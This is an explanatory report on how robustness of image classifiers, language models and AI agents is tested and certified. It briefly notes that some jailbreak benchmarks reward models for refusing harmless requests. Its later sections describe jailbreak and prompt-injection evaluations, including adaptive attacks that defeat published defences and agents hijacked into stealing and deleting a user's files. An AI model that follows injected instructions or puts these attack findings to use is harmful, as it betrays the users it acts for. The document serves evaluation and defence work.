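The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The radius is a Euclidean distance, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with p, which separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of length 0.3 lowers the top answer's probability from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote can change. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the tester doesn't need to know how the network works internally.

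Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and took a one-sided lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If about 90.3% of the copies get the top answer, the bound is 0.9. Using a lower bound may make the radius smaller than necessary, but it reduces the risk of overestimating p, which could make the certificate false.

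The confidence level refers to this second error. For each image, unlucky noise samples have at most a 0.1% chance of leading the tester to certify too large a radius. If the bound on p is correct, every attack within the radius fails, so the 0.1% is not the share of attacks that succeed. Across 1,000 certified images, the tester should allow for about one false certificate. A supplier who reruns the procedure until the radius is large enough loses the guarantee.

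Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that got 67% right without an attack. At a radius of 3.0, they certified 12%, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. A product also has to use the classifier's vote over noisy copies of the input for every prediction, because the guarantee doesn't apply to the original classifier.

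### Random tests without a proof

Smoothing uses random samples, but its guarantee comes from the theorem. Random testing alone supports a much weaker conclusion. If a tester makes 3,000 random changes to an input and sees no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

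Like the failure probabilities in ISO/IEC's draft Part 3, this bound applies to random changes but not to changes an attacker searches for. At ε = 0.34, slightly above the safe limit, the sorting machine fails only if a is near the lowest value the budget allows and b is near the highest. About 0.02% of random changes meet this condition, so a tester who tries 3,000 has a 52% chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker who knows the formula finds one on the first attempt.

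Some verification tools report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, a competition entry based on sampling and optimisation, can do so when its search finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound.

### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may amount to "security theater" if users misunderstand the guarantee. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input that would change the model's answer, whether or not the current answer is right.

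Suppose an attacker has already moved the machine's readings from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5. The margin is now −0.5, so the machine wrongly rejects a good part, and a verifier can correctly prove that it will keep rejecting the part for any further change below one sixth. Attackers can aim for errors that are provably stable in this way. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the region around the altered input where the error is certified to persist.

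The choice of distance measure can also make a certificate look stronger than it is. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values. A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 1 covers a change of the full 255 brightness levels to a single value, but only about 0.66 of a level per value if all of them change equally. An attack with the common budget of 8/255, which allows every value to change by up to 8 levels, could therefore go far beyond that radius. These certificates usually don't cover rotations or backdoors. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommend restricting access to them.

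The best reply is that a certificate remains valid when attacks improve. In the 1,000-image example, a new attack could reduce the number of answers that survive, but not below the 350 proved robust. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee does not depend on the attack method, but they doubt that this helps much in practice, because a supplier who advertises a guarantee may neglect other defences.

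The position paper's main argument is also weaker against a standard than against a product in use. A deployed program has no correct label for an image it receives from a stranger, so a certificate can't show whether someone has tampered with the image. A tester has labelled images, and certified accuracy counts only correct answers. If it is 35% on a random sample, then on roughly 35% of similar images no attacker within the budget can succeed. The paper therefore gives a strong reason not to show users a certificate as a sign of safety, but it doesn't rule out using certified accuracy as a test result.

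### Certificates as a basis for a pass mark

Two laboratories that run the same verifier on the same network and images should nearly always get the same proofs, so certified accuracy is highly repeatable. Results can differ when a proof takes close to the time limit, so a standard would have to specify both the limit and the hardware. Randomized smoothing adds a small random error. Certified accuracy measured on a random draw of 1,000 images still has a sampling margin of about three percentage points.

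Comparing products is harder because the score depends on the verifier as well as the network. On the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, the winning tool proved 127, the third-placed tool 88 and a deliberately simple one none. The designers had removed the images that a basic method could prove, which exaggerates the gap. A standard could allow any sound verifier, since a proof is valid whichever tool finds it. Even so, a network that is easy to verify would score higher than an equally robust one that is not. Suppliers would then have a reason to give up ordinary accuracy for easier proofs, so the standard would also need to set a minimum for it.

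The main strength of certificates is their stability. For an unchanged network and a fixed set of images, the certified score can only rise as verifiers improve, apart from corrections to faulty proofs. A standard could combine this score with accuracy under attack. If the certified accuracy is 35% and the accuracy under attack is 52%, the system passes a threshold of 30% and fails one of 55%, and no later attack or proof will reverse either result. A threshold of 50% leaves the result open, so the standard would need a rule for whether such a system passes. If the network is retrained or converted to another number format, both the proofs and the attacks must be repeated.

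A robustness proof is often as weakly related to harm as an attack score is, because someone still has to choose a perturbation budget that matches a real threat. One competition benchmark uses movements of a robot's camera instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The winner proved 93 of its 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot crossing a floor would probably shake its camera more than that.

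Small control networks are more promising. Another benchmark contains networks with two to six inputs, such as positions and speeds, and the task is to determine whether a safety condition holds in every state within stated limits. The winner proved the condition in six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples in the other six. With so few inputs, engineers can define the property directly in terms of the dangerous outcome, so a standard for controllers of this size could reasonably require a proof.

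## Experiments on whether robustness scores for classifiers hold up

Most classifiers in use are far larger than the controllers that verifiers can check completely, so their robustness scores come from attacks. Such a score is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack might have made the classifier mislabel more of the images. Researchers have attacked published defences again with better methods, and the scores have usually fallen.

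### How an attack can fail on a weak model

Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on the gradient of the loss function, which measures the model's error. The gradient shows how quickly the loss would grow as each pixel changes. If the gradient is zero, the attack has no direction to follow, even when an adversarial example is close by. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Rounding alone can cause it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, works with probabilities that the classifier calculates from its raw class scores. With two classes, if the right one leads by m, the probability of the wrong one is:

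1 ÷ (1 + eᵐ)

If the lead is 200, this probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is stored as zero in single precision, so the gradient is zero too. Dividing every raw score by 100 cuts the lead to 2 and raises the probability to 12%, which makes the gradient usable. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the classifier still gives the same answers.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed on a published CIFAR-10 model that the scale of a classifier's output scores can change the result of a robustness test. With the original scores, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and the PGD attack achieved little. When they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack found many more errors. A supplier could therefore improve a test result, even by accident, by multiplying the model's output scores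 by a large constant.

Some reported robustness scores are impossibly high. One defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% under attack at ε = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture the same shade of grey. The classifier can give only one answer to identical pictures, so with ten equally common classes it would be right about 10% of the time at best. The other 30 points must come from a failure of the attack used in the test.

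### Re-examinations of published defences

Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017, and a year later Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of nine defences from one conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes these results as part of a persistent cycle of broken defences.

Developers improved their testing. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The table gives six of the results.

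| Defence | ε | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

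The new attacks sometimes took little work, as with the ensemble defence. Its developers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and further steps made no difference. Repeating the attack three times from random starting points brought it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and works back towards the original, and a few repetitions reduced accuracy to zero. An honest laboratory could have stopped at any of these points and reported the accuracy it had measured.

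Other defences, such as k-Winners Take All, took more thought to attack. k-Winners Take All makes the network's output jump when the input changes slightly, so the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points smoothed out the jumps.

The three defences in the table that kept substantial accuracy all used adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples. Adversarial training seems to account for most of the accuracy they kept. The mixup model scores 42.5% without the mixup step, so that step added little more than one percentage point. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same type of network over 40%.

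Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so breaking all 13 doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. But every development team that replied to them accepted that the attacks worked. No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This is awkward for standards bodies, which would like to prescribe a procedure that any competent laboratory can follow.

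### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that use different loss functions and set their step size automatically. They begin with large steps, check progress at set points, and halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss. The third searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't hinder it.

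Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. Across 43 models, the most effective version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with a loss function that Croce and Hein had designed to avoid the scaling problem. A test specification that required only "PGD", without naming the loss function, would allow either figure. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

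*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a common procedure with a public leaderboard. It limits perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, with a separate list for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. The maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. The leaderboard flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Outsiders can submit results from adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard also shows any that are lower than AutoAttack's.

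This reliability comes partly from excluding difficult cases. RobustBench doesn't accept classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that use randomness, or that solve an optimisation problem for each input. A standard couldn't refuse to test such products, and randomness in particular needs its own rule. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined misclassified the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, an attacker who submits the unaltered picture 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error.

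The procedure looks fairly stable for the models it accepts. In a 2021 version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an extra attack lowered the scores of the top three models by no more than 0.06 points. Those models use adversarial training, which has held up well, and the extra attack came from the developers' own evaluations. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a later attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

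The best score on that 2021 leaderboard was 66.56%. The highest among ten leaderboard models in Talluri's paper is 71.07%, though newer entries may have passed it. A classifier with that score still misclassifies nearly three in ten images under attack.

### When two laboratories run the same attack

The same attack can give different results because several software libraries have their own versions of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) applied the results to certification.

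AttackBench runs each implementation against nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Every attack gets 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which produces the model's answer, or a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. The benchmark records the smallest successful change the attack finds within this limit, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one.

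It then compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest change that any implementation found for each image. For both, the benchmark plots robust accuracy against ε and measures the area under the curve. If C is the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero, then:

optimality = (C × ε₀ − area for this attack) ÷ (C × ε₀ − area for the best attack)

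An attack that always matches the best one scores 100%. The benchmark averages the scores over the models and ranks the implementations separately for each way of measuring the size of a change.

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly. The best attack needs changes of size 1 and 3 to make the model misclassify them, and the tested attack needs 2 and 3. C is 1, ε₀ is 3, and the areas are 2 for the best attack and 2.5 for the tested attack. The tested attack's optimality is (3 − 2.5) ÷ (3 − 2), or 50%. With a budget of 1, a laboratory using the tested attack would report 100% robust accuracy instead of 50%. With a budget of 2, both attacks would give 50%. So a difference in optimality shows that two attacks differ in strength, but not how far apart their scores will be at a particular budget.

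The differences between tools were large. The original code for APGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, had an average optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when the budget limited the sum of all pixel changes. The version in ART, a widely used library, had 26%. For changes measured by Euclidean distance, the gap depended on the model:

| CIFAR-10 model | Original APGD code | AdvLib version | ART version |
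|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| Certified defence | 81.1% | 70.6% | 59.0% |
| Adversarial training, confidence-calibrated | 96.6% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| k-Winners Take All | 92.8% | 95.8% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.0% | 95.7% | 54.3% |

A laboratory that checked its software on the undefended model would have found the three versions almost equally good. It would then have used a much weaker test on some of the defended models, which are the ones a supplier is likely to submit for certification.

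Cinà and colleagues traced the 26% result to ART's restart setting. ART's version restarts the attack five times from random points, while the original code starts once, so ART used up its queries before it had tried smaller changes. Restarts normally help an attack, and with no query limit the ART version might have done better. Its poor result is partly due to the benchmark's query limit, which is a good reason for a standard to state the limit it uses.

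The original code sometimes performs worse than a library's version. On ImageNet, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, it had an optimality of 39.1%, compared with 97% for AdvLib's version, which uses a different loss function. Programming errors also made some attacks crash.

The choice of attack also matters. On CIFAR-10 with a limit on the change to each pixel, APGD averaged 97.5%, while the fast gradient sign method, one of the two attacks in ISO/IEC's draft, averaged 62.9%. No attack reached 100%, which supports using several together.

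Suppose two laboratories test the classifier from the 1,000-image example against a pass mark of 55%. Both use APGD at the same ε, as instructed. The first flips 430 images and reports a robust accuracy of 52%, so the classifier fails. The second uses a weaker version of APGD, flips 330 images, and reports 62%, so the classifier passes. A supplier who knew this would choose the second laboratory. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool.

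The laboratories can settle such disagreements fairly simply by exchanging their altered images, confirming that each is within the budget, and counting every image that either attack caused the model to misclassify. Finding an adversarial example takes skill and computing time, but checking one takes a single run of the model. If the weaker attack found 40 images that the stronger one missed, the combined total is 470 and the robust accuracy is 48%. Averaging the two scores would make no sense because each is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lower score is always closer to it.

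### Other kinds of perturbation

A score that passes all these checks still applies to only one kind of change. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in a picture by about 0.03 each, a total of up to 96. If the budget instead limits the total change to 10, the attacker can change ten values from darkest to brightest and leave the other 3,062 alone. Adversarial training on the first kind of change includes no examples like the second.

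Talluri tested the ten leaderboard models against attacks with separate limits on the largest change to the input, the sum of the changes and their Euclidean length. All ten came from the leaderboard's list for attacks that limit the largest change. On average, their accuracy was 23.5 points below their leaderboard-style score under the most damaging type of attack, and 12.3 points below it across all the types. Attacks with a limit on the sum lowered accuracy the most.

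The size of the fall depends on the budgets, and there is no natural way to equate a largest change of 8/255 with a total change of 10. A stronger attack might also have produced a larger fall, because the one Talluri used for total changes did much worse in AttackBench than the best one available. The result is good evidence that robustness carries over poorly, but a standard couldn't correct every score by subtracting 23.5 points.

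An earlier and broader benchmark, *MultiRobustBench* (2023), includes colour shifts and small movements of pixels. According to Talluri, it covers 16 models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and the worst-case results were below random guessing. Any classifier fails if the change is large enough, so this finding also depends on which strengths the benchmark includes. But models that do well on average can still have a serious weakness, which an attacker will look for.

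A standard that asks for a worst-case score has to define "worst case". Suppose 520 of the 1,000 images survive an attack on pixel values, 400 survive a colour shift, and 300 survive both. Taking the lower of the two scores gives 40%, which is roughly what Talluri does. If the attacker can choose the method for each image, the score falls to 30%. The second figure is more relevant to security, and the laboratory can calculate it from the same test runs.

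### Auto-ART and its list of standards

Talluri's Auto-ART is an open-source program that combines many of these checks. It first checks for signs of gradient masking and estimates robustness from the distances between classes inside the network, without running an attack. It then runs several kinds of attack, compares the results with thresholds and writes a compliance report. In a test on ten models, the attack-free estimate put 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as their AutoAttack scores. This could help a developer decide what to test first, although Talluri tuned the estimate's rating bands on the same ten models.

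The program maps its results to seven documents:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion profile for generative AI, AI 600-1
- two lists of security risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation, one for language models and one for AI agents
- Article 15 of the EU's AI Act
- ETSI EN 304 223
- ISO/IEC 24029-3.

This mapping can help a company organise its evidence, but it can't show that a product conforms, because Article 15, NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC draft set no pass mark. When Auto-ART reports a pass, it applies limits that Talluri or the user chose.

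Auto-ART's own measures also need work before an assessor could rely on them. Its main test for gradient masking raises a warning if the average size of the gradient is above 0.1. A vanished gradient has a size of zero, so the model on which PGD failed in Croce and Hein's experiment would pass. Auto-ART can also compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't, which should reveal the problem, but its combined rule requires two of three warning signs.

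Its overall security score has a different fault:

score = 0.4 × ordinary accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified accuracy

A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy scores 0.38 if every attack defeats it. A program that gives the same answer for every picture is right 10% of the time with ten equally sized classes, and no attack can change its answer. It scores 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.02, or 0.46, so it ranks as more secure than the classifier.

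Talluri's interpretation of the results is sometimes too strong. The paper presents one model as passing a 40% threshold in an ordinary test, while the wider test exposes its weakness. But the model originally scored 70.69%, so a fall of 23.5 points would leave it at about 47%, still above the threshold. Auto-ART is a useful collection of tests, and it rightly emphasizes several kinds of change, but its compliance reports shouldn't count as independent assessments.

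### What a standard would have to fix

Attack-based scores can be repeatable if laboratories use the same code, settings and images. They are comparable between products of a similar type under one threat model, as on RobustBench. They are less stable, although new attacks have lowered the scores of well-tested, adversarially trained models only slightly. Of the four properties, a relation to harm has the least support. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and none of these experiments measured harm in use.

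A standard could ensure the first two properties by specifying an attack suite, its software version, and settings such as the loss functions, step sizes and number of restarts. It should also set the compute budget in queries per image. A fixed budget may be too small for some models, so the laboratory should double it and check that the score barely changes. The ensemble defence would have failed this check at ten steps and passed it at 250.

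Laboratories should also have to show that their attack works by checking that it succeeds on every image when given an unlimited budget. This check would have caught one library's version of APGD, which succeeded on 7.6% of images after a single query. It would probably have missed ART's version, which succeeded on 99.3% of images for the same model but needed to change them more than necessary. So laboratories should also test their software on a few defended reference models with known results.

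Because suppliers can design products to withstand a fixed suite of attacks, the standard could add an adaptive test, in which an independent expert has a set number of days to attack each product. Experts differ in skill, so the results wouldn't be suitable for ranking products. They could still overturn a pass, since a valid adversarial example counts no matter who finds it.

The certificate should state an expiry date. The research doesn't establish a particular period, so a standards body would have to weigh the cost of retesting against the speed at which attacks improve. It could choose two years, for example, and require an earlier test if the supplier changes the model or a new attack lowers the reference models' scores by more than an agreed amount. The laboratory should keep the original images and settings so that it can trace any fall in the score to the new attack or to a change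 in the product.

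## Experiments on attack success rates for language models and agents

Text has no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget for images. A one-word edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime also has no original prompt to stay close to. The tester therefore has to fix other conditions: the attacker's goals, the number of attempts at each goal, the effort put into each attempt, and who or what judges success.

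### The number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 attempts and more than 99% in 500, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some requests are easier than others. Suppose a tester tries 100 forbidden requests on two models. On the first, every request works 1% of the time. On the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do. Both models have an average success rate of 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each request, about 63 requests will have worked at least once on the first model and one on the second. For a given average rate, differences between requests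 always lower the share of requests that work at least once.

Repeated attempts raised the attack success rate when NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% on a single attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded for every task, and the average would have been close to 100%.

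Attempts are also not independent if an attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the chance of success, or if the provider suspends the account after several suspicious messages. A standard that covers the risk over 100 attempts should therefore require the laboratory to run 100 attempts, because an estimate calculated from the single-attempt success rate could be far too high or too low.

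### Rates that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate. Many published comparisons fail the first condition because the researchers counted attempts differently.

In one comparison on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The researchers collected 392 answers per request for the new attack and used a scoring program to pick the most harmful, but they collected only one answer per request for the established attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

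The established attack had an advantage because it ran 500 rounds of optimisation on each request before the researchers collected its single answer. The attack's standard form uses 512 queries per round, or 256,000 per request. A testing standard therefore has to count the queries an attacker uses to prepare an attempt as well as the attempts themselves.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran an experiment with 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 models. They varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are and collected 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose much more as randomness increased. Repeating a request helps an attacker little when the model answers almost identically each time. Randomness gives many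 requests that would otherwise almost always fail a small chance of success per attempt, which can add up to a large chance over 49 attempts.

Simply repeating a request may explain much of the apparent success of elaborate jailbreaks. An earlier study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline was a single attempt at the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and many of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but laboratories should report the success rate of repeated unaltered requests next to any jailbreak's score.

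The choice of requests can also make an attack success rate misleading. The same earlier study's set of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps, which most people would not consider harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, clearly would not in two, and was borderline in seven. A model that refuses harmless questions looks safer on such a list than one that answers them.

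### Errors by the judge

Human judges are too slow for tens of thousands of answers, so most testers use another language model as the judge. If a is the true attack success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average:

measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, which makes the second system look safer. This happens if the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes for the first system, and 76% and 16% for the second.

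Judges differ from one another even more. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) compared five candidate judges for a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks. They applied jailbreak techniques to 921 items with known correct labels. The last column below gives the rate each judge would report, calculated from its error rates, for a system whose true rate is 20%.

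| Judge | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

A system could pass or fail almost any limit depending on the judge. The fourth judge comes closest to the true figure, but only because its errors nearly cancel out. In 1,000 answers, it would miss 77 of the 200 successes and count 103 failures as successes. Goel and colleagues chose the first judge because they considered missed successes worse than false alarms.

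A laboratory that knows a judge's error rates can correct for them:

a = (measured rate − F) ÷ (T − F)

But the judges' error rates may not apply to the system under test. Claude 2.1, for example, had an unusual way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. People would therefore have to label a sample of answers from each product, and ideally from each type of attack.

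### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Experimenters also choose how hard the attacker tries. Many developers test their language-model defences on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to each one. The defences fell into four groups: extra instructions to the model, training on examples of attacks, filters that screen inputs or outputs, and checks that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't know. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack method they thought most likely to work. They also held an attack contest with more than 500 people.

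Most of the 12 defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that add instructions, the rates were as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% under adaptive attacks. For MetaSecAlign, which relies on training, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

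An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison is between one program and hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. But a laboratory can't replace its human testers with this program and expect to find every weakness.

Nasr and colleagues read every successful attack themselves, because an automated judge is also a model that an attack can fool. They followed each defence's original test procedure, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. They gave the attackers a lot of computing power and did not study how much harder each defence made an attack. Even a defence with a 95% attack success rate may still stop people who give up after a few attempts. But the results are strong evidence that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is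 a very poor guide to whether a defence will stop a determined attacker. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier found the same with 13 defences for classifiers.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons released a draft of its jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, in October 2025. The test first sends a system 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as hate, privacy and self-harm, and records the share of answers that a judge rates as safe. A program then rewrites every prompt with each of a set of publicly known jailbreak tactics, and the same judge scores the new answers. The main result, the Resilience Gap, is the drop in the share of safe answers from the first set of prompts to the second.

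Each system also gets one grade for its answers to ordinary prompts and another for its answers under attack. Every grade except Excellent depends on how the system's share of unsafe answers compares with a reference system's. The grade boundaries on MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, imply that the reference system gave unsafe answers to about 15.4% of ordinary prompts.

| Grade | Unsafe answers | Relative to the reference |
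|---|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.1% | no comparison |
| Very Good | up to 7.7% | up to half |
| Good | 7.7% to 23.1% | half to 1.5 times |
| Fair | 23.1% to 46.3% | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Poor | 46.3% or more | 3 times or more |

MLCommons tested 39 text systems, all with openly available weights, and published the results without naming the systems. Under attack, the average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, 35 systems received a lower grade, and none did better than Good. On a smaller test with only two tactics, the safe rate for five systems that also accept images fell from 83.25% to 57.98%.

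The judge's errors make these figures hard to interpret. The average unsafe rate under attack was about 40%, which is what the chosen judge would produce if the true rate were about 20%. If the judge had counted 29.7% of every system's safe answers as unsafe, even a perfectly safe system would have been graded Fair. At least two systems were graded Good under attack, so the judge's false-positive rate must have been lower for them. It was probably also lower on ordinary prompts, where the average unsafe rate was only 20.1%, so part of the Resilience Gap may come from the judge.

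The result also depends on which tactics are in the set, because the benchmark weights them equally. Suppose one tactic produces unsafe answers 40% of the time and another 10%. The average is 25%, which earns a grade of Fair. Adding a third tactic that works 4% of the time lowers the average to 18% and raises the grade to Good, even though an attacker would still use the first tactic. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics dampen the effect of strong ones, and they want a set that represents how people attack systems in practice.

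MLCommons had planned to release the full version of its jailbreak benchmark, v1.0, in the first quarter of 2026. In February, it instead published v0.7, which classifies single-message attacks and describes how to build benchmarks from that classification (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons states that v0.7 is not a benchmark release. Each attack belongs to exactly one category, so two laboratories can check whether they have covered the same kinds. The release also recommends examining a judge's accuracy for each kind of attack, because an average can hide kinds that the judge often gets wrong. In June, MLCommons still listed the v0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark.

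### Official tests of agents

AI agents use tools such as email and file storage, which exposes them to prompt injection through the material they read. In January 2025, CAISI tested an agent's resistance to these attacks with help from red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. In each scenario, the agent received a legitimate task and encountered data that contained malicious instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task. Success is easier to judge here than in a jailbreak, because a tester can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or running a program.

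The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. The red team then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on other tasks in the same office, where the best one worked in 81% of cases. The new attacks also succeeded in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, which they weren't designed for. The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure doesn't indicate how vulnerable current products are. The experiment shows how a model can get much better at resisting known attacks and still be easy to hijack.

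CAISI also found that success rates varied widely across its five malicious tasks, which averaged 57%. The tasks ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Another task, running a malicious program, had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. This agent would have met a 60% limit on the average, so a standard for agents should set separate limits for the most damaging actions.

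The security company Gray Swan later hosted a much larger contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan in March, gives the totals as 464 people and more than 272,000 attacks. Participants hijacked every model at least once, so none would have met a standard that allowed no successful attacks. However, attack success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure.

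Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A laboratory could therefore collect attacks from tests of strong models and use them to identify weak products with little effort. This would be less useful for the most resistant model on the market, because testing it requires attacks developed against that model.

### Tests of current models

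Attack success rates per attempt are now low for some of the leading models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates were 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons in November 2026. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public contest the same month, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six for an even chance of success against the most vulnerable model and about 231 against the most resistant. Needing 231 attempts would deter a casual user more than an attacker who automates them.

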